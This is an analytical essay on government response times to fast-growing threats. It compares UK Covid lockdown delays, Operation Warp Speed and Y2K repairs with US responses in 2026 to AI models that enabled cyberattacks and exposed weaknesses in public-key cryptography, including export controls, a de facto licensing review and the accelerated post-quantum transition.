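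Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, described the same difficulty to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. By 12 March 2020, Britain had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths. In the hearing transcript, *22 November 2023* (2023), Whitty recalled that people were "really not able to conceptualise" how soon such small numbers would become very large. If cases double every 3.6 days, 590 become more than 120,000 in four weeks.

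British advisers also overestimated the doubling time, at first believing that cases were doubling every five or six days. At 5.5 days, 590 cases become about 20,000 in four weeks, a sixth of the other figure, so a minister who did the arithmetic correctly would still have been badly wrong. The inquiry also concluded that government scientists had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*.

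Experts with computers can make a similar mistake over many years. The International Energy Agency repeatedly projected too little solar capacity, which Winter and Bullock use as a warning about prediction. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts, the agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The projection implied average growth of about 12% a year, but capacity grew about 40% a year up to 2016.

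The agency's analysts understood compound interest, so the bias that Wagenaar and Sagaria measured doesn't explain why they assumed, year after year, that growth was about to slow. Their main scenarios largely assumed that governments would keep to existing or announced policies, though the agency has long said that its scenarios aren't forecasts. In practice, governments added subsidies, factories expanded and panels became cheaper, which encouraged more purchases.

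### Britain from January to March 2020

British officials knew about the new virus almost from the start. Around New Year, England's deputy chief medical officer sent a bulletin about it to the head of the government's advisory group on new viral threats, according to emails in the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers during a crisis, first met about the virus on 22 January (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). By the end of January, the embassy in Beijing had reported that Hubei province was locked down.

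Ministers did little with this warning. Graham Medley, a disease modeler on SAGE, testified that by February it was clear the National Health Service would be overwhelmed, according to the BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. The governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80% of the population. It also became clear that the system for testing people and tracing their contacts was too small for a pandemic. The inquiry's chair, Hallett, called February "a lost month" in *Module 2 Report*. Part of the reason was misleading assurance that Britain was well prepared, which its second place in the 2019 preparedness index would have supported.

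England's first COVID-19 death was on 5 March. On 12 March the government told people with a fever or a persistent cough to isolate themselves. Containment had failed by then, but scientists didn't advise abandoning it because they didn't know how far the virus had spread. Whitty, the chief medical officer, also didn't want Britain to be the first country to give up on containment, according to Pym in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*.

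By 13 March, officials could see that there were several times more cases than they had thought, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. On 16 March the government advised people to avoid social contact, and whole households to stay at home if one member had symptoms. On 23 March it ordered a lockdown. No government in the United Kingdom had planned for one, and the inquiry found that a lockdown was already unavoidable when ministers first considered it (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*).

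How long the government delayed depends on which warning it could have acted on. Counting from 13 March, it took three days to issue its advice and ten to impose the lockdown, which is fast for a decision of that size. Counting from SAGE's first meeting, the same steps took 54 and 61 days. Most of the avoidable delay came before 13 March, when too little testing hid the size of the outbreak. The outbreak was doubling every 3.6 days, so better testing that revealed the problem when it was a quarter as large would have given ministers about another week.

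### What one week was worth

Hallett concluded that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or about 23,000. The figure matches an estimate by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They fitted a transmission model to data on deaths, hospital patients, virus tests and antibodies in seven regions, then reran it with different lockdown dates. In the model, locking down a week earlier cut deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (plausible range 15,900 to 38,400), while locking down a week later raised them to 132,800.

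The doubling time alone predicts a larger benefit from acting a week sooner. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) estimated that confirmed cases in England at first grew by about 21% a day, doubling every 3.6 days. At that rate an epidemic grows 3.8-fold in a week, so stopping it a week sooner, with everything else unchanged, should prevent 74% of cases.

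The difference probably comes mostly from how people behaved between 16 and 23 March. Arnold and colleagues found that once the advice of 16 March took effect, growth in cases fell to about 6% a day, a doubling time of 12 days. After the lockdown took effect, cases fell by about 4% a day. An earlier lockdown would therefore have replaced a week of slow growth, in which delay added fewer cases than it would have during faster growth.

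Their growth rates allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if the government had brought only one of the two measures forward by a week.

| Measure taken a week earlier | Estimated effect on the first wave |
|---|---|
| Advice and lockdown (Arnold and colleagues) | 74% fewer confirmed cases, 34,000 fewer deaths |
| Advice alone, from the same growth rates | Nearly 60% fewer confirmed cases |
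| Lockdown alone, from the same growth rates | About 40% fewer confirmed cases |
| Lockdown (Knock and colleagues) | 47% fewer deaths, or 23,000 |

The two estimates of an earlier lockdown's effect are fairly close, although one counts cases and the other deaths. Deaths may not fall by the same proportion as cases, partly because the virus kept spreading in care homes after the lockdown began. Care homes accounted for an estimated 28% of COVID-19 deaths by August.

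On these figures, giving the advice a week earlier would have helped more than ordering the lockdown a week earlier, because it would have ended the fastest growth sooner. This fits Hallett's view that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. But the calculation assumes that people would have followed the advice just as closely on 9 March, when they had seen fewer deaths and less alarming news from abroad. If they had followed it less closely, the benefit would have been smaller.

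### The dispute over the lockdown

David Paton, an economist at Nottingham University, rejects the inquiry's estimate in UnHerd (2025). He cites the statistician Simon Wood's finding that infections in England were already falling before each of the three national lockdowns. He also cites a review combining many studies, which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and an international study, which found that countries that acted earlier did not have lower excess deaths. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modeling as settled fact.

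As the critics say, the 23,000 figure comes from a model. Both Knock and Arnold infer the lockdown's effect from how the epidemic changed around the time the lockdown began. If people became more cautious that week for other reasons, the models would overstate the lockdown's effect.

Wood's finding is harder to dismiss than the averages because it concerns the timing in England. In Arnold and colleagues' analysis, confirmed cases stopped growing between 3 and 7 April. Most of these tests were for hospital patients and health workers, and the delay between infection and testing is uncertain. If it was typically 12 days, new infections began to fall between 22 and 26 March, around the start of the lockdown. If it was 15 days, they began to fall between 19 and 23 March, and more of the fall was due to the advice.

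If Wood is right, the lockdown saved fewer lives than Hallett believes, but the timing of the whole response still mattered. In that case, people stopped the growth by following advice or acting on their own fears, and doing so a week earlier would still have prevented many infections. Paton's example of Sweden, which relied largely on voluntary measures and had low excess mortality, raises doubts about compulsion more than about acting early.

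The international comparisons are weak evidence about how much difference locking down a week earlier would have made in England. Governments with fast-growing outbreaks had more reason to lock down early, so early lockdowns could be associated with high death tolls even if they saved lives. An average across many countries also combines outbreaks that were doubling every few days with outbreaks that were already shrinking.

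*Estimating time-dependent contact* modeled three lockdowns on each side of the Irish border and simulated starting each one a week or two earlier. In most cases, the earlier start substantially reduced hospital admissions over the next 50 days. Starting the second lockdown a week earlier had no clear effect, because people had begun to reduce their contacts before the lockdown started.

Paton also argues that the economic and social harm of lockdowns far exceeded any plausible benefit. Hallett accepts that lockdowns did lasting harm to children's education, people's health and the economy, but doesn't weigh it against the lives saved, as a cost-benefit analysis would. The harm lockdowns do is also a reason to act early. Arnold and colleagues estimated that taking both measures a week sooner would have cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

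The figure of 23,000 deaths also covers only the first wave. The inquiry doesn't claim that an earlier lockdown would have lowered the death toll for the whole pandemic, which reached 227,000 in the United Kingdom. Knock and colleagues warn that, unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward, an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave because fewer people would have been immune.

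### Acting late again

By autumn 2020 British ministers had seen exponential growth, and they had more tests, better data and months of warning about a second wave. They still acted late, which Hallett called "inexcusable". The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but did not begin a two-week lockdown until 23 October. If cases were doubling every two weeks, they would have grown about 2.4-fold during those 18 days. In England, Boris Johnson repeatedly changed his mind about tougher measures, and the second lockdown began only on 5 November.

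Ignorance of exponential growth can't explain most of this second delay. Restrictions would do certain and immediate harm to businesses and families, while waiting offered some hope that milder measures would work. Still, delay wasn't inevitable. Scotland's government quickly imposed strict local measures, and Hallett found that cases there grew more gradually and that Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

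All four governments did better in 2021. When the Delta variant arrived, they postponed plans to relax restrictions so more people could get vaccinated first. Ministers had learned from earlier mistakes, but delay was also easier to justify, because each week now protected more people and the public could see when the restrictions might end.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, aiming to deliver 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. Companies usually wait for good trial results before they pay for large-scale production, because most experimental vaccines fail. The government took on much of that risk by paying for factories, equipment and doses while the trials were under way. It supported six vaccines that used several technologies, so one failure wouldn't end the program.

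The contracts divided the risk differently. Moderna received public money for development and, in August, $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer paid for its own development, but in July the government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine. The program's total commitments eventually reached about $18 billion. Regulators authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. U.S. regulators never authorized two of the other four vaccines, one from AstraZeneca and one from Sanofi and GSK.

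The government accepted this waste because delay was expensive. Spread evenly over two years, the pandemic's estimated $16 trillion cost to the United States comes to about $22 billion a day. By that rough measure, the whole program would pay for itself if it ended the pandemic one day sooner. The same reasoning wouldn't justify paying early for a product that people could safely wait for.

Companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, according to the US Government Accountability Office, far short of the program's original target. About 300,000 Americans had already died of COVID-19 when the first vaccinations began. No vaccine program could have kept up with the virus at its early rate of spread. Seven months passed between the announcement and the first authorization, long enough for almost 60 doublings at the rate England saw in early March 2020. Distancing,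 masks and lockdowns slowed the spread enough for the vaccines to be useful when they arrived.

### The year-2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Banks might miscalculate interest, and equipment that relied on dates might shut down. Programmers had known about the flaw for decades, but most organizations put off the repairs until the 1990s. A 1993 article in *Computerworld* by the engineer Peter de Jager helped publicize the problem.

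President Clinton set up a council in February 1998 to coordinate the American response to the Year 2000 computer problem. The White House told federal agencies to finish repairing their essential systems by March 1999, which left nine months for testing and for agencies that fell behind. Congress passed a law in October 1998 that gave companies some legal protection when they shared information about their repairs. The federal government spent more than $8 billion, and the Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion in total.

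When the date arrived, little went wrong. The Pentagon temporarily lost some information from its spy satellites, and there were many smaller faults, but power, banking and air travel continued almost normally. People still disagree about how much the repairs helped. Italy, Russia and other countries that had prepared much less also avoided disaster, though they may have relied less on old software or benefited from fixes that American companies had made. The episode is good evidence that governments and companies can meet a deadline, but weaker evidence that all the spending was necessary.

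The number of faulty programs also didn't double while officials debated, and everyone knew the date the damage would begin.

### What made fast action possible

In both programs, officials could describe the result they wanted and check whether they had it. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and see what failed. Vaccine makers could give tens of thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and count who became ill. Money could speed up the work because people already had a good idea of what to do. Repairing dates was tedious but mostly routine, and scientists had studied messenger RNA, the basis of Moderna's and Pfizer's vaccines, for decades before the pandemic.

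Most of the companies involved also wanted the programs to succeed. A bank with faulty software would lose customers, and a company with a working vaccine would make a profit. Governments strengthened these incentives by sharing financial risk and limiting lawsuits. Federal law protected vaccine makers from most injury claims, much as the 1998 law protected companies that disclosed their progress on date repairs.

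Some AI risks lack most of these conditions. No one knows when a dangerous capability will appear. A model that passes every safety test may still fail when someone finds a new way to misuse it. Researchers also don't know how to guarantee that a very capable AI system will do what people intend, so ten times the funding might not produce a solution ten times as fast. And safety work can cost an AI company sales, whereas date repairs and vaccines were good for business.

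Other AI risks are closer to the two successes. If a test shows that models can help people make a particular biological weapon, a government can pay for vaccines and protective equipment before anyone attempts an attack. It can also set its own deadlines, as the White House did when it required repairs by March 1999. Congress could apply Warp Speed's method to the secure testing facility that FAS proposes by paying several teams to develop the missing protections at once and accepting that some would fail.

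## How governments responded to AI-found security weaknesses in 2026

In 2026, AI models became able to carry out large cyberattacks and then found mathematical weaknesses in codes that protect the internet. Nobody knew in advance when this would happen, whereas programmers who repaired software for the year 2000 knew when the damage would begin. US officials had made few specific preparations for the attacks, but they had spent ten years preparing for a different danger that required the same remedy as the weakened codes.

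### From Mythos to the export controls

IFP argues that the federal government was largely unprepared when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, despite more than a year of warnings that AI was approaching this level of capability. In the days after release, the White House hurriedly set up a task force from several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Yet weeks later CISA, which helps defend power grids and hospitals, still had no access to Mythos and so could not use it to look for flaws in utilities' systems.

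President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier AI in May. The White House postponed the ceremony amid visible disagreement inside the administration, according to *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026), and the order Trump signed on 2 June was narrower than many in Washington had expected. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days of early access to new models, instead of the final 30. Besides setting up the voluntary review, the order told federal agencies to strengthen their own defenses. It left the Treasury, NSA and CISA to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to the letter from Senator Budd's office, so a company could not tell from the order alone whether its next model would qualify.

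Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, probably because a company can't easily check every customer's nationality. They returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

A withdrawal that short gives defenders little time. It also did not restrict models from other countries. On 16 June, four days after the withdrawal began, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a downloadable model about four months behind a leading American model in cyber abilities. If that gap is typical, restricting American models can keep a capability from attackers for only about four months, so the restriction is worthwhile only if defenders use that time well.

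### A voluntary review that companies can't safely refuse

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for covered frontier models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about the framework.

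Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* also describes the arrangement as licensing in practice. The June order does not legally require a permit, but any company that considered refusing a review in July knew that officials had just taken a competitor's best models off the market. Knowing this could lead a company to seek approval anyway.

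A formal license would at least come with published criteria, and usually with a deadline and a way to appeal. Officials have a reasonable argument for keeping the tests themselves secret, because a published threshold could show attackers which abilities worry the government, and a developer could train a model to score just below it. But telling companies which models the review covers, how long it takes and who decides would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

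Stratfor argues that limits on releases threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The size of any slowdown depends on how long the limits last. Even at METR's latest doubling time, a company would lose only a little of its lead during a review that reliably ended after 30 days, but it couldn't plan around a review with no fixed end.

In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered cyberattacks on advanced systems might be months away, not years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. More than 100 companies repeated the warning on 27 August in an open letter, described in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They singled out hospitals and water treatment plants. Reviewing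 new models does not give these facilities the money and skilled staff they need to improve their defenses.

### Why codes need replacing before anyone breaks them

Much of the internet's security relies on public-key cryptography. It lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key, and lets a computer check the digital signature that shows who sent a message or software update. The older methods depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve, such as finding two large prime numbers from their product. A large quantum computer could solve those problems, but nobody has built one yet. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems, which researchers believe neither quantum nor ordinary computers can solve.

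An attacker doesn't have to wait for a quantum computer to start stealing secrets. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, warns that adversaries may collect encrypted information now and decrypt it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca turned this danger into a simple test. An organization is already late if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to replace the code > years until someone breaks the code

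Suppose a hospital must keep records private for 25 years, needs five years to replace its encryption, and uses encryption that will stay secure for another 15. The first two periods total 30 years, twice the third. A record sent today will become readable ten years too soon, and one sent just before the replacement is finished will become readable 15 years too soon. The hospital should have finished the replacement ten years ago, even though its current encryption is still unbroken.

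Signatures are less urgent because a forger who breaks a signature method in 15 years can't use it to send a false software update today. The replacement only has to be in place before the break. This is probably why the June order gives agencies until the end of 2030 to protect the secret keys of their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 to protect the signatures.

### Ten years of preparation

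NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, called for post-quantum methods in December 2016. Cryptographers around the world submitted candidates and spent years attacking one another's work. In 2022, researchers broke two well-regarded candidates with ordinary computers. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024, seven years and eight months after the call.

Replacing the old methods takes longer still, because they are built into software, network equipment and chips. The presidential memorandum NSM-10 set a 2035 target for federal systems, according to Mondaq. In July 2024 the White House budget office estimated that upgrading priority systems between 2025 and 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion, MeriTalk reported. Much of the money would replace equipment that can't run the new methods. The estimate excludes classified and military networks, and the budget office described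 its uncertainty as "high, but expected".

The June 2026 order brought the main deadlines forward by four or five years but supplied no money, since agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". Spread evenly over the original 11 years, $7.1 billion is about $650 million a year. Spending all of it between 2027 and 2030 would require almost $1.8 billion a year. The real figure should be lower, because some of the work is already complete and some can wait. In a memo of 24 June, the budget office told agencies to remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030 and allowed later phases to run to 2035, according to MeriTalk.

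The order also put the National Cyber Director in charge, jointly with the head of the budget office. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, had recommended that the director coordinate the national strategy, but in August 2025 the director's office had no comment on the recommendation. The order also required CISA to help owners of critical infrastructure plan their own replacements, in the same year that the president proposed a large cut to CISA's budget.

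### What AI found

Governments had expected the threat to cryptography to come from quantum computers. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that researchers using Mythos had greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist those computers. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery put no working systems at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old ones and could test the new ones harder before relying on them.

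On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattice problems, the mathematics behind most of the new standards, after showing the results to the government and outside cryptographers. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the company said the results had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice methods.

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a more serious warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum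 cryptography* (2026). Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

On 21 October, NIST approved its transition report, which discourages use of the main older public-key methods after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). Six weeks later, on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch to them, and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods.

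On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They explained in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the flaws have always existed in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the new standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates they found the flaws. They also now plan to replace the codes in their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

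Government plans look slow beside that date. The June order gave NIST until 19 December 2026 to start a trial replacement on some of its own systems, and until the end of 2027 to finish it. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep to their schedules, they will have replaced the codes in all their systems at least six months before NIST has to complete its trial. The companies have newer systems and more money, and NIST may well speed up. But agencies that planned to learn from the trial will get its lessons late.

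### How long the responses took

The response delay depends on which warning it is measured from and what counts as action. For cryptography, the companies have kept the date of the first warning secret. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* cites a Reuters source who said a pause in Anthropic's code-breaking research began in October. If the pause followed the company's first report to the government, officials had the warning by then.

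| Government action | Counting from | Until | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force and bank meeting | Release of Mythos | Spring 2026 | Days |
| Executive order on frontier AI | Release of Mythos | 2 June 2026 | Three months at most |
| The same order | Earlier warnings about AI cyberattacks | 2 June 2026 | More than a year |
| Export controls | Testing center's apparent tests | 12 June 2026 | Days |
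| Public advice to replace codes faster | October 2026 | 2 December 2026 | One to two months |
| New keys in the most important federal systems | October 2026 | End of 2030 | Just over four years |
| The same keys | NIST's call in December 2016 | End of 2030 | 14 years |

The government issued advice and orders within days or months, but advice doesn't protect a system until someone changes the software. Those changes have barely begun in response to the cryptographic findings. The bank meeting and the executive order did not by themselves repair any of the flaws that Mythos could exploit.

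The harm from a given delay also differs between the cases. The length of tasks that AI can complete grows at a roughly measurable rate, whereas a code may resist attack for decades and then fail after one new idea. The formula for warning time is therefore little help for codes, and only replacing them early reliably reduces the danger.

### What earlier work on standards bought

If NIST had first asked for new methods in October 2026 and worked at the same pace, its first standards would have appeared in mid-2034, or in August 2030 at twice the pace. By this estimate, having the standards ready saved the government between four and eight years. In an emergency NIST could have approved methods with less testing, but the failures of 2022 show how dangerous that might have been. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA's guidance also allows larger versions of some established methods as a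 stopgap, so the government would have had some protection even without the new standards.

Some of this was luck, because officials chose the new methods to resist quantum computers, and the weaknesses that AI found happened to be in the old mathematics. A later model could find one in the new mathematics, so Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to swap one method for another as the best measure of readiness. Most organizations don't know everywhere they use a given cryptographic method, so they have to search system by system, and without good records they would have to search again after the next discovery. The June order calls for CISA guidance by mid-March 2027 on a standard list of the cryptographic methods inside each product. With such lists, a second replacement could be much cheaper than the first.

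No comparable work was ready when Mythos appeared. The testing center existed but had a small budget, and officials halted its publications in June. An agency can't develop a standard defense against every flaw an AI might find in ordinary software, but other preparations would have been useful whatever the next model could do. For example, CISA could have had an agreement for immediate access to new models, and hospitals could have had emergency staff to install patches.

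### What depended on companies' choices

In both cases the government relied on companies to volunteer what they knew. Neither June order appears to oblige an AI company to report that its model has found a weakness in a widely used code. The order on cryptography does call for a rule on how federal contractors handle reports of weaknesses in their own systems, but a proposal isn't due until March 2027.

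Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to report these findings promptly. Their own systems use the same cryptography, and each could expect a competitor to make similar discoveries soon. A company would have more to lose by reporting a danger in its own best-selling model, especially after the export controls of June. Foreign developers may not report to Washington at all. Both companies acknowledge that labs outside the United States are also doing research, and their separate discoveries suggest that others could find weaknesses too.

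After the companies had reported, the government did not tell the public which methods were affected. This may have kept attackers from knowing where to look, but it also left the owners of ordinary systems guessing. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive said his company had been briefed and the matter was "a big deal". Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice and called the switch a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

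The official warning called for immediate acceleration but denied an immediate threat. These messages were consistent, since a secret that someone records today may need protection now even if nobody can read it yet, but few readers would work that out from the warning. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed version of the year-2000 repairs, without the years of planning and testing. A rushed replacement could shut down the systems it is meant to protect.

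### Speed and improvisation

The speed of several U.S. government responses in 2026 is evidence that governments can keep up with AI. The White House formed a task force within days of the release of Mythos. The Commerce Department used its export powers ten days after the June order, and in December NIST responded publicly one day after the NSA's warning.

Other events in the same months suggest that officials improvised. Commerce used an export law to control a domestic product release. The White House wanted companies to follow a framework it would not publish. CISA, the agency that defends critical infrastructure, waited weeks to see the model it was supposed to defend against. IFP wants a larger testing center, so it has an interest in presenting the government as unprepared, but CISA's lack of access is a specific failure that doesn't depend on IFP's general judgment.

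The second reading explains more of what happened in June. Officials could act quickly because an existing law let them stop one company with one order, but their speed is little evidence of whether the order was wise. They reversed it in less than three weeks, and the public still can't see the evidence for the order or the reversal. In December officials had a much sounder basis for their advice, because cryptographers had tested the replacement standards in public for years. The government could recommend the right action without revealing what the companies had found.

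### The dispute over research

The next decision, whether to limit AI-powered cryptography research, may be harder. Sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request, and that the agency was considering much broader limits. Researchers might need security clearances for sensitive work, ordinary customers might no longer be able to use AI to look for weaknesses in codes, and the NSA might see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

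Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was right to decide how companies do such work and who sees the results. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that other industry figures and independent experts insist that controls would harm national security. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed.

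A short pause could still be worthwhile if it gave the most exposed systems time to change their codes before details leaked. It couldn't plausibly last until federal agencies finish in 2030 or later, given how closely foreign models follow American ones. The proposed first look raises a separate problem. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may sometimes gain from keeping a weakness secret. Soghoian would instead have NIST speak for the government, and would brief outside cryptographers and let them talk. The rules could also reduce the voluntary reporting the government relied on in 2026, because a company that expects a report to end its research has a reason to search less carefully or wait longer before telling anyone.
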